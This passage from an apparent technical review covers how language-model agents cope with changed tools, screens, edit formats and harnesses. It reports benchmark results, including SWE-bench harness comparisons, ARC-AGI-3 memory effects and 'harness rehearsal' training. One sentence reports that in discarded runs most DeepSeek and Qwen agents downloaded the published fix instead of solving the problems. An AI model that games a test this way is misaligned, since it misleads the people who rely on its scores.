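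Like the people who practised with many cursor rotations, the model seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of change rather than to adapt to change in general.

Reinforcement learning on transactions alone raised success with schema discovery from 7% to 49%, but only when the environment rejected invalid calls. This suggests that the model learned something broader, possibly to read the schema more carefully. However, the 49% comes from a single training run, and the score reached only 20% under slightly different settings. On the four existing benchmarks, reinforcement learning on the mixture added an average of 3 points on trained schemas and 0.3 on the others.

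### Tools that drift after deployment

Liu and colleagues designed some of their schemas to be awkward, but real tools usually change gradually as developers rename fields, leave old examples in the documentation and add new functions. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy simulated such changes for Qwen3.5-9B in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (October 2026). They designed the changes themselves, then compared them with 11 entries in the public changelogs of the software companies Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched directly, three were similar, and two were larger redesigns that the experiment didn't cover.

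On 300 requests taken from dialogues, outdated examples in the tool descriptions lowered the score by 1.3 points and renamed arguments lowered it by 0.7. Scores on the original tools vary by about that much between repeated runs. Adding one similar-looking tool lowered the score by 4.7 points, nearly as much as all three changes together (5.0). Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor how a tool catalogue grows more closely than small wording changes.

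However, each of these requests originally came with only one tool, so the model had no choice of tool until the experimenters added another. They also renamed arguments, not tools. The result therefore doesn't show that renaming a tool in a longer list is harmless.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested that case and found large losses. They gave models lists of up to ten tools and changed only the correct one. For example, they renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` but kept its accurate description. The table gives the percentage of requests where a model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool.

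| Model | Original list | Correct tool renamed | Its description reworded | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

These models are much stronger than most of the models that coped with meaningless names in the tests by Liu and colleagues. One likely reason for the different results is that Liu and colleagues renamed every tool, so no familiar name was left to mislead the model. In the currency example, `currency_conversion.get_latest_rate` stayed in the list and looked like the obvious choice, although it can't return a rate for a past date. Qi and colleagues also ran the models without extended reasoning and scored only a single turn, so the models couldn't recover from an error message. Longer reasoning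 or a retry might prevent many of these mistakes.

They then tested whether the mistakes come from habit, and found that models use familiar tool names as a shortcut. To measure habit, they removed the tool list, sampled ten answers to each request and recorded how often a model gave its most common tool name. Across six models, that name appeared in 61% to 78% of answers on average. Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly about 5% of the time when the correct tool had that name. When they replaced the tool with an equivalent one under another name, the error rate ranged from 18% for requests where the habit was weakest to 79% where it was strongest.

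Five existing methods for reducing tool errors lowered the error rate on the kind of tool list their developers had tuned them for, but none lowered the average over six kinds of list. With Gorilla, one of the five, Llama-3.1-8B's error rate fell from 22.7% to 13.2% on the original list but rose from 50.4% to 58.9% when the correct tool had a new name. A sixth method, which trains on altered names, reduced errors when tools were renamed but increased them when descriptions changed or similar tools appeared. Liu and colleagues also found that training helps mainly with the changes it includes.

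Qi and colleagues' own method uses a small classifier to estimate, from the model's internal activity, how much the model's habit conflicts with the current tool list. If the estimate is high, the software strengthens the model's attention to the names and descriptions in the list. When tools were renamed, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 50.4% to 8.6%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a model only through an API can't apply it.

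Chattopadhyay and colleagues add software outside the model that checks whether a call names an available tool and supplies the required arguments. If a call fails this check, the model receives a list of the errors and one chance to rewrite the call. With all the simulated changes in place, this repair raised Qwen3.5-9B's success from 71.7% to 81.3% on the dialogue requests and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 requests from BFCL. A second attempt without the error list reached only 72.7% and 61.0%. Part of the repair's gain came from fixing mistakes that the changes hadn't caused. The repair hardly helped Llama-4-Scout, which often left out the tool's name.

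This check can't catch a valid call with a wrong value. Such calls accounted for only 2 of the 67 failures that the changes caused, but deeper changes to tools may cause more of them. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents noticed plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

### Agents that work through a screen

Some agents use software through the same screen as a person. The model receives a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and fields, or both, and replies with clicks and keystrokes. If it clicks by position, a change of resolution can make it miss. Suppose the harness shrinks a screen 1,920 pixels wide to 1,280 before the model receives it. The harness then has to multiply the model's coordinates by 1.5, so a click at (600, 400) in the screenshot lands at (900, 600) on the real screen. If the screen becomes 2,560 pixels wide and the screenshot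 is still 1,280, the same button is now at (1,200, 800), and a harness that still multiplies by 1.5 misses it. Multiplying by 2 fixes this, but there is no such formula for a menu that has moved or a button with a new icon.

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. They could change the apps' appearance and content while keeping the tasks the same. They tested seven agents on 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, in eight versions of the apps. Some versions had a dark theme, a black-and-white theme or an ornate handwriting font. Others had German text, longer descriptions or deliberately misleading descriptions.

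Results were fairly stable within one version but varied widely between versions. The small model Kimi-VL-3B averaged 63% on the version where it did best and 4% on the one where it did worst. UI-TARS, a model specialised for operating screens, was five times as likely to invent impossible actions in some versions as in others. These ranges overstate how much an agent depends on appearance alone, because they combine different kinds of change. A dark theme is an equivalent change, an ornate font makes text harder to read, and a misleading description supplies false information.

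*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 42 everyday disturbances, including pop-ups, delayed loading, larger fonts, a rotated phone screen and incoming calls. Six of the seven agent frameworks used GPT-5.5, and the seventh used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had three attempts at every task with and without the disturbances, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. Retention ranged from 86% for the most robust agent to 21% for the least.

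Most of these agents share a model, so much of that difference probably comes from the software around it, although two of the seven ran on phones and had different tasks. Many of the disturbances are degrading changes. For example, a pop-up hides part of the screen, and closing it uses one of the ten steps that Wu and colleagues allowed, so an agent that handled every pop-up correctly could still run out of steps.

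Both experiments altered the apps artificially. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) points out that real apps also differ persistently between users, because each person's history and records change what appears on the screen, and that few tests cover these differences.

### The same task by code, browser and mouse

An agent can often do the same job by calling a program's functions or by clicking through its screens. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) compared these methods on 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a business program. In a typical task, the agent must fill customers' orders on time at the lowest cost, using existing stock, suppliers and the factory. A coding agent could write programs that read and changed Odoo's records directly. A browser agent received a text description of each page and chose which elements to use. A third agent received only screenshots and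 used a mouse and keyboard. The same software graded all three by checking the final records.

| Route | Claude Opus 4.7, tasks solved within five attempts | Claude Opus 4.7, cost per task | GPT-5.5, cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.7% | $5.37 | $5.28 |
| Browser | 44.3% | $76.88 | $17.65 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 38.3% | $32.71 | $16.25 |

Claude scored 73% as high in the browser as it did with code, and 63% as high with the mouse. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude with code but worse with both the browser and the mouse, so a ranking based on one interface doesn't hold for another. Two open-weight models never solved a task with the mouse. Neither this comparison nor the tests with altered apps included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and newer models may lose less of their score when the interface changes.

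As tasks became harder, the browser agents' success rate fell from about two-thirds of the coding agents' rate to about one-third. Averaged over the models, browser agents solved 46.5% of the easy tasks and 7.7% of the hard ones, while coding agents solved 70.5% and 22.3%. Hard tasks involve more orders and suppliers, and a browser agent has to open and fill in many of these records one by one, while a program can process them in a loop.

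Rana and Ivanov caution that they compared whole systems, so the gaps don't measure the effect of the interface alone. The coding agent could also use its programs to search for the cheapest plan. The screen agents couldn't run code, which may explain part of their worse results. An experimenter could separate this effect from the interface's by letting the screen agents run calculations without direct access to Odoo's records.

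## Coding agents moved to a different harness

The Odoo comparison changed the agent's entire interface to the program. Coding agents allow a narrower test, because many harnesses do the same job with slightly different tools. For example, every harness needs a way to edit files, but a model trained with one edit tool may write calls that another rejects.

### Invented fields in an edit tool

Pi, an open-source coding agent, lets a model make several replacements in a file with one call. The model supplies the file's path and a list of edits. Each edit has an `oldText` field for the passage to find and a `newText` field for its replacement. The programmer Armin Ronacher, in *Better Models* (July 2026), found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that aren't in the schema, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `cost`. Pi rejects such calls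 and prompts the model to try again.

In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, both passages were byte-for-byte correct, so the model had chosen the right edit and got only the form of the call wrong. Older Claude models and the OpenAI Codex models he tried didn't make this mistake.

The failure depended heavily on context. It never appeared when Ronacher asked for an edit in a fresh session. When he continued one user's long session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, and removing the model's earlier reasoning from the session halved that rate. The model can usually recover from a failed call by retrying. If every attempt failed independently with probability 0.2, an edit would take 1.25 attempts on average, and three failures in a row would happen 0.8% of the time. But failures may cluster, because each retry happens in the same session that triggered the first failure.

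The errors disappeared in Ronacher's runs when he turned on Anthropic's strict mode, which presumably uses *constrained decoding*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawn from a list of probabilities. Suppose it has finished `newText` and gives 80% to the bracket that closes the edit and 20% to a comma that would begin another field. Constrained decoding checks both options against the tool schema, sets the comma's probability to zero and rescales the rest, so the bracket gets 100%. The model's weights stay the same, as the robot policy's weights did when software converted its motions for a new gripper.

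Ronacher suspects that the errors arise because Anthropic trained the newer models by reinforcement learning in Claude Code, its own harness, or in something similar, but Anthropic's training setup isn't public. Claude Code's edit tool takes a path, an old string, a new string and one optional field, `replace_all`. Ronacher read the program's code and found that it silently discards unknown fields and accepts several alternative names for the known ones. In such a harness, a call with an invented field still succeeds and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage it. A model that expects one optional field after the two strings might add one in Pi's tool too, and make up a name because it never learned one.

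Some evidence supports one step of this argument. When Liu, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on rewritten tool schemas, it learned to follow them only if the environment rejected invalid calls. Pi's format is harder to write than Claude Code's, because long passages of code have to go inside a nested list, but older Claude models wrote it without this error. That suggests something in training changed, but it doesn't show what.

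Ronacher gives no failure rate for the same models in Claude Code. Claude Code discards unknown fields, so the models could invent them just as often there without any user noticing. Finding out would require comparing the raw tool calls in both harnesses.

### Three ways to edit a file

In February 2026, Can Bölük, in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, reported a broader test of edit tools. He maintains a variant of Pi, and he changed only its edit tool while running sixteen models (one more than the title suggests). He compared three formats:

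- With *patch*, the format of OpenAI's Codex, the model writes a block of text that describes the changes under strict formatting rules.
- With *replace*, which Claude Code uses, the model reproduces the old passage exactly, including every space, and supplies the new one.
- With *hashline*, Bölük's own design, the harness labels each line with its number and a short code calculated from its content, such as `2:f1`. The model names the lines to change by their labels.

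For each of 180 tasks, his software took a file from React, a code library for building web pages, and introduced a small bug, such as a flipped true-or-false value. The model received a description of the bug in plain English and had to restore the original file. Each model attempted every task three times.

Patch was the worst format for nearly every model, and hashline matched or beat replace for most. The weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1's score rose from 6.7% to 68.3%, and Bölük attributes its low starting score to failed patches that hid its ability to write code. Patches from Grok 4, a stronger model, failed 50.7% of the time. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% less text because it no longer had to keep retrying.

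Bölük invented hashline, so the models had presumably never practised it, yet most did at least as well with it as with replace. An unfamiliar tool can therefore be easier to use than a familiar one if it requires less of the model. For example, a model that copies each token correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce a 300-token passage without error 74% of the time and a four-token label 99.6% of the time.

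The results have several limits. Hashline gives the model extra information in its labels, so switching from replace to hashline changes more than how the model writes edits. Bölük tested his own format on one codebase, and counted a correct repair as a failure if it differed from the original file. The tasks also described the bug and its location, so most of the work was making the edit, whereas finding the bug is often harder in real programming tasks.

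The edit tool may matter much less to a strong model on such tasks. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's edit tools and tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 difficult repairs. The number it solved changed by at most one, presumably because it could still edit files with terminal commands.

### Open models in four harnesses

Programmers more often replace the whole harness than a single tool. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) built software that intercepts a harness's requests to its usual model and sends them to a different one. They used it to test open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on GitHub.

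The four harnesses differ considerably. Developers of open models have recorded most of their public training examples in OpenHands. Claude Code and OpenCode offer a separate planning stage before edits. mini-SWE-agent is a program of about 100 lines that lets the model type only terminal commands.

The table shows the share of problems each model solved in one attempt. SWE-Lego, SERA and Nex-N1 are fine-tuned from Qwen3-32B, and Nebius is fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B.

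| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Best minus worst | Worst as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% | 21.0 points | 28% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% | 44.2 | 16% |
| SERA | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% | 27.8 | 49% |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% | 35.2 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 13.6 | 51% |
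| Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% | 29.3 | 41% |

Base Qwen3-32B fell from 29% in OpenHands to 8% in mini-SWE-agent, a drop that later fine-tuning can't have caused. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the gap between harnesses, because the spread in points is wider for every fine-tuned model than for either base model. But a model that starts at 29% has fewer points to lose than one that starts at 53%. Base Qwen3-32B kept 28% of its OpenHands score, the smallest share in its family. SWE-Lego kept 71%, SERA 49% and Nex-N1 31%.

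The other family fits their claim better. In the other three harnesses, Nebius scored 93%, 72% and 41% of its OpenHands score, while its base model scored 106%, 110% and 56% of its own. Some of these percentages are rough because the researchers measured only one of the OpenHands scores themselves (the 29.0%) and took the rest from earlier publications.

Fine-tuning also helped outside OpenHands, where the fine-tuned models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 6 to 30 points. SWE-Lego, which was trained on OpenHands recordings, gained 24 points in OpenHands and 30 in mini-SWE-agent. Much of what it learned must therefore have been useful outside the harness where it trained.

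### Unreadable calls and planning habits

The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode, where it scored 8.4%, lower than its base model. SWE-Lego writes its tool calls in a format that OpenCode can't parse, so most of its attempts contained no action that OpenCode could carry out. The score is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model could program there. A short program that translates the tool calls into OpenCode's format might recover much of the loss.

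SERA and Nex-N1 initially failed in Claude Code for another technical reason. Their developers had trained them on texts of up to 32,768 tokens, but Claude Code reserves up to 32,000 tokens for each reply. That can leave only 768 for the conversation and Claude Code's own instructions and tool descriptions, which take about 16,600. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' text limit before measuring the scores in the table.

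The researchers attribute much of the remaining gap to planning habits. Harnesses differ in whether they prompt for a written plan and in how they guide a model from searching to editing, and a model may learn one harness's pattern during fine-tuning. To test how much planning matters, the researchers ran another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, in Claude Code with plans from different sources. It solved 42.8% of the problems without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

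A good plan clearly helps, but the harness stayed the same throughout this experiment, so the result can't explain a drop in performance when an agent changes harness. A plan from a stronger model can also contain part of the solution, such as which file has the fault.

In the next experiment, they fine-tuned the same model on 576 successful recordings of GLM-4.7 planning and then solving problems in Claude Code.

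| Harness | No plan, before → after training | Own plan, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, used in training | 42.8% → 52.8% | 48.2% → 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% | 47.4% → 49.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% | 37.2% → 42.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues interpret this as a planning skill that transfers, with gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-SWE-agent. Those gains are the difference between the trained model using a plan and the untrained model working without one. When both models are tested under the same planning condition, the gains shrink to about 2 points in OpenCode and 4 to 5 in mini-SWE-agent, compared with 8 to 10 in Claude Code. Most of the benefit was therefore specific to the training harness, and the OpenCode gain is small enough that it could be due to chance.

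A version of the model trained only on the planning stage improved by 11 points in Claude Code, even when it wrote no plan. The researchers infer that it had absorbed Claude Code's way of organising work. But the recordings contain about 25 planning steps per problem, and these involve searching and reading files, so the model may instead have learned to use Claude Code's tools. The researchers acknowledge that harnesses differ in tool formats and memory as well as planning, and that their experiments don't fully isolate planning.

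### Seven models and an unchanged rerun

Small gains like these are hard to interpret without repeated runs. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points. In their own October 2026 study, they ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many runs unchanged. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest problems, and four also attempted the other 447 that worked in the test setup.

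The agents had no internet access because in an earlier set of runs, which Liu and Han discarded, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix. Web access would have changed the interface far more than a new harness does.

On the hardest set, changing the model changed the outcome of 26% of problems between two runs, twice as many as changing the harness or rerunning the same setup. The pass rate changes by less than this, because newly solved problems cancel out newly failed ones. The harnesses also had no particular problems that they reliably solved when others failed. In two-run comparisons with the Qwen models, two harnesses got different results on the same problem in both runs 12 times. The same harness solved the problem both times in 5 of these cases, and a different harness solved it each time in the other 7, which is about what chance would produce.

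The larger set allows more precise comparisons (two numbers in a cell are two runs, and the Claude Opus column covers 391 of the problems):

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7% | 78.2% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 95.1% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5%, 70.3% | 79.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 93.1% |
| OpenCode | 66.6% | 70.1% | 82.9%, 84.3% | 93.4% |

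These four models give twelve pairs of harnesses to compare. For eight of them, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points (at 90% confidence). The other four all involve OpenCode and a Qwen model.

The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of one reply. When a reply reaches the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. With a higher limit, successful attempts on the affected problems rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could be chance.

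DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hardest problems in each of two runs with OpenCode, but only 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, its scores with the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other. A harness that works better for one model or one set of problems may therefore be no better for another.

GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but did not solve detectably more problems. One reason for the higher cost is that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

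### Why one study found large losses and the other small ones

The choice of model explains much of the difference between the two studies. Across Liu and Han's two problem sets combined, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 66% in Claude Code, 68% in mini-SWE-agent and 63% in OpenCode. The older Qwen3-32B, which is similar in size, solved 23%, 8% and 18% in the same harnesses. The older model's score was about two-thirds lower in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, while the newer model's was slightly higher.

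Thangarajah and colleagues' fine-tuned models learned by imitating recordings from a limited range of harnesses, and even the base models were much weaker than those Liu and Han tested. Newer models may cope better because their developers trained them with more kinds of tools, or because they generally follow unfamiliar instructions better. Neither study varied the newer models' training, so their results can't separate these explanations.

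The studies also used different versions of OpenCode, 0.0.55 in one and 1.18 in the other. Liu and Han removed technical obstacles before testing, for example by installing a search program that OpenCode would otherwise have tried to download, while Thangarajah and colleagues kept SWE-Lego's unreadable calls in their results. Such incompatibilities matter to someone who installs a model and a harness without modifying them, but their size depends on details that an engineer can often fix.

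Ronacher's finding is also compatible with small differences in score between harnesses. A model that gets one edit call in five wrong can still solve the problem by retrying, so the errors may increase cost and running time without lowering the final score.

### When the harness discards the agent's memory

The gap between harnesses is much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, where an agent has to discover the rules as it plays. The score runs from 0 to 100 and compares the number of actions the agent needs on each completed level with a human baseline. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. That run used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, the model scored 70.3%, a figure from ARC Prize that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

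The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard one keeps the visible replies and game states but discards the model's private reasoning after every action. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, it drops the oldest turns. It prompts the model to write down anything worth keeping. The adapted harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and replaces old turns with a summary.

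ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for the previous Astra model at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort hardly affects the score when the harness keeps the model's reasoning, but from "low" upwards it matters a great deal when the harness discards that reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely reason. Without its past reasoning, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again after every action. Keeping its reasoning and summarising old turns together raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.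 Oddly, the newer model scored higher with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness as a common test for all companies' models. It argues that the harness supplies everything needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what to write down. The change might therefore be close to equivalent for a perfect note-taker, but it is degrading for a model that fails to note a fact before the harness drops it, because that fact may be lost for good. ARC Prize now reports both scores. Its co-founder, François Chollet, accepts general settings that are open to all of a company's customers but rules out harnesses built for the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

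Lencevicius (2026) tested the effect of lost memory in *When the Harness Decides Success*. In his artificial tasks, a model saw a fact early and needed it much later to choose one of ten options. With the full history, GPT-6 Luna was right in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model was still right every time if it could look the fact up again. If it couldn't, it was right in only 15 of 200 episodes (7.5%), roughly the rate of guessing.

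Inviting the model to take notes raised the score to 28.5%. The notes contained the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and the model used it every time. Guessing in the other episodes would add about 8 points, which together with the notes would account for nearly all of the score. The model rarely wrote down the right fact, probably because it couldn't tell in advance what it would need.

Lencevicius then took the ARC-AGI-3 gap apart for another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, by changing the harness in steps. The scores are averages over four games:

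| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (standard harness) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising the old turns instead of dropping them closed 86% of the gap, although the model still lost its private reasoning. The score rose in all four games, by 5 to 95 points. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the average by 27 points, and keeping the private reasoning raised it by 36.

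These contributions are rough estimates, because each score in the table comes from one run per game. Two runs of one game with the standard harness scored 58 and 18. Lencevicius also replaced one run in the third row after changing the length limit for summaries. Counting the original run would raise that row's average to 49.7 and cut the contribution of kept reasoning from 57% of the gap to 35%. He chose the four games partly because their published gaps were large, so the average gap over all the games is probably smaller. The decomposition shows that lost memory can produce a gap of this kind, but the causes may contribute in different proportions to GPT-6.2 Astra's 30-point loss.

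Being able to look things up again may also explain why most coding agents lost so little when their harness changed. Claude Code and OpenCode summarise or trim a long conversation, and mini-SWE-agent stops when the conversation gets too long. In all three, the program under repair stays on disk, so an agent that has lost a passage from its context can open the file again. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules an agent has worked out exist only in its notes and reasoning, and once the harness drops them, the agent has to discover them again by playing.

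## Separating knowledge of a task from skill with its interface

When a coding agent fails in a new harness, its score doesn't show whether it never learned to fix the bug or learned how but can't do so through the new interface. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by teaching a model the task and the interface from separate sets of examples.

The student, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, learned to imitate successful attempts at the training tasks by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which worked through several harnesses. The tasks came from four benchmarks: MedAgentBench (patient records), Reasoning Gym (automatically generated puzzles), AppWorld (simulated everyday apps) and BFCL (function calls). For each benchmark, the researchers used three harnesses in training and kept a fourth for testing only.

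BFCL's multi-turn tasks allow the cleanest comparison because all four harnesses offer the same functions and task descriptions, and differ only in their instructions and in the format of calls and results. One harness takes native tool calls, which have a built-in format. The other three take calls that the model writes into its reply as JSON, Python-style lines or XML. The table gives success rates on 200 test tasks, and the rates for trained models are averages over four training runs.

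| Format of the training examples | Native calls | JSON | Python-style | XML (never in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% | 20.6% |
| Native calls only | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% | 1.3% |
| JSON only | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% | 15.8% |
| Python-style only | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% | 17.8% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 20.5% |

Training on native calls alone cut the model's success rate with JSON from 33.5% to 0.1%. The same weights solved 53.8% of the tasks with native calls, so the model could still do many tasks that it could no longer do in JSON.

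The model writes both JSON and Python-style calls as ordinary text, and training on one did not lower success with the other. Training on either did lower success with native calls. Success may drop most when the new format is least like the one the model practised, but four formats are too few to establish that.

### Harness rehearsal

Imitation teaches the task and its interface together. Lee and colleagues separated the two with *harness rehearsal*, in which the instruction supplies the solution and the model only has to carry it out. One BFCL rehearsal, in paraphrase, is:

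1. Call `ls(a=True)` to list the files, and read the result.
2. Take the first name in the list without a leading dot, and call it V. Then call `touch(file_name='rehearsal_<V>.txt')` with V filled in, which creates a file of that name.

The instruction doesn't contain V, so the model has to make the first call correctly and read V from the result before it can write the second. It doesn't have to work out what a user wants or which functions would achieve it. Rehearsal for Reasoning Gym is even simpler, since the model only copies a string such as `-3.0 - 3.0i` into a file and never receives the puzzle which that string answers.

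The researchers then chose one target harness per benchmark and trained the student on task examples from the other harnesses, on rehearsal in the target harness, or on a mixture of both. For MedAgentBench and Reasoning Gym, the target was Terminus-2, which the model operates by sending commands to a terminal. These are the success rates in the target harness, from one training run each:

| Benchmark | No training | Task examples from other harnesses | Rehearsal | Both |
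|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, native calls | 44.6% | 8.5% | 32.5% | 58.8% |
| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 34.4% |
| Reasoning Gym, Terminus-2 | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.0% |

On BFCL, either kind of training alone made the model worse than no training, but training on a mixture of the two made it 14 points better. If the two separate effects added up, the mixture would have scored 44.6 − 36.1 − 12.1 = −3.6%, which is impossible. It scored 62 points more than that. By the same calculation, the mixture scored 27 points above the sum on MedAgentBench and 15 above it on Reasoning Gym. The mixture beat both single kinds of training in all four training runs on every benchmark.

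The 58.8% also nearly matches the 59.0% scored by a model trained on task examples in all three formats, including native calls. Once the model could write native calls, it could therefore make full use of what it had learned from the JSON and Python-style examples.

The model that scored 8.5% succeeded on 47.4% of the same test tasks when it wrote its calls in JSON, and on 52.5% when it used Python-style calls. In the low-scoring training runs, about 40% of its turns contained a call written as text in one of these formats, although the harness needed a native call. Rehearsal cut that share to about 1%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model kept its knowledge of the tasks but could not express it.

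Researchers could test this conclusion without further training by adding a translator for the misplaced calls, like the decoder Liu and colleagues use for rewritten tool schemas.

### Does rehearsal also teach the task?

Rehearsal might help by revealing information about the tasks, such as which functions tend to follow one another. Lee and colleagues ran several checks for this.

Rehearsal in native calls alone, with almost no task content, was enough to cut success to 0.0% in JSON and 0.1% with Python-style calls.

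The mixture's larger number of examples didn't account for its success. When the researchers repeated the task examples to match the mixture's size, the score with native calls was 7.8%. When they shrank the mixture to the original number of examples, it still reached about 57%. Rehearsal in the wrong harness didn't help either. With JSON rehearsal added to the task examples, the score with native calls was 13.5%, compared with 23.6% for the run without it.

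MedAgentBench has ten kinds of task, and the rehearsals covered only four. Adding rehearsal raised success on the six other kinds from 8.6% to 42.6%, almost the same gain as on the rehearsed kinds (5.9% to 42.5%). Among the rehearsed kinds, the two that involve reading records gained 81 and 58 points, but the two that involve writing them gained only 1 and 7. Rehearsal may therefore have taught some useful ways of requesting records as well as how to use the terminal.

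The model that demonstrated the rehearsals was another possible source of leakage, because it had already trained on task solutions in the target harness. The researchers repeated the experiment with a demonstrator that had no such training, Qwen3-32B, and the mixture lost only about 3 points on BFCL and MedAgentBench.

On Reasoning Gym, this change removed the two-by-two pattern. Rehearsal alone reached 48.8%, and adding task examples didn't raise the score (44.4%). Rehearsal had only taught the student to copy strings into a file, so it must already have been able to solve many of the puzzles. This supports the distinction between knowing a task and being able to use its interface, but it also means task examples add little when a model already has the knowledge. Task examples also didn't help on MedAgentBench with native calls as the target, where rehearsal alone scored 39.6% and the mixture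 scored 36.6%.

Three people also sorted a sample of 100 failures into task errors and interface errors. From their labels, the researchers estimate that rehearsal cut interface errors from 71.5% to 10.5% of all attempts on BFCL, and from 78.8% to 59.7% on MedAgentBench. An automatic classifier put the MedAgentBench rate after rehearsal at only 25.4%. Its labels differed from the human ones on runs that wrote a wrong answer and then got stuck repeating invalid calls, which contain both kinds of error.

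These controls make it unlikely that leaked task content explains most of the gain. The small size of the models is a more serious limitation. The researchers repeated part of the work with Gemma-3-4B-it, another small model, and found the same pattern on MedAgentBench. It scored 25.9% with task examples from other harnesses, 17.6% with rehearsal and 42.6% with both. Larger and newer models usually lose much less performance when their harness changes, so their scores may rarely fall to nearly zero.

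### Why reinforcement learning did less damage

Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning through a single harness. They used text commands on MedAgentBench and Terminus-2 on Reasoning Gym.

| Benchmark and test harness | No training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, text commands (used in training) | 36.1% | 45.8% | 59.8% |
| MedAgentBench, native calls | 24.3% | 18.6% | 25.1% |
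| MedAgentBench, XML | 50.1% | 46.3% | 57.2% |
| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 5.0% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| Reasoning Gym, Terminus-2 (used in training) | 18.8% | 52.9% | 41.1% |
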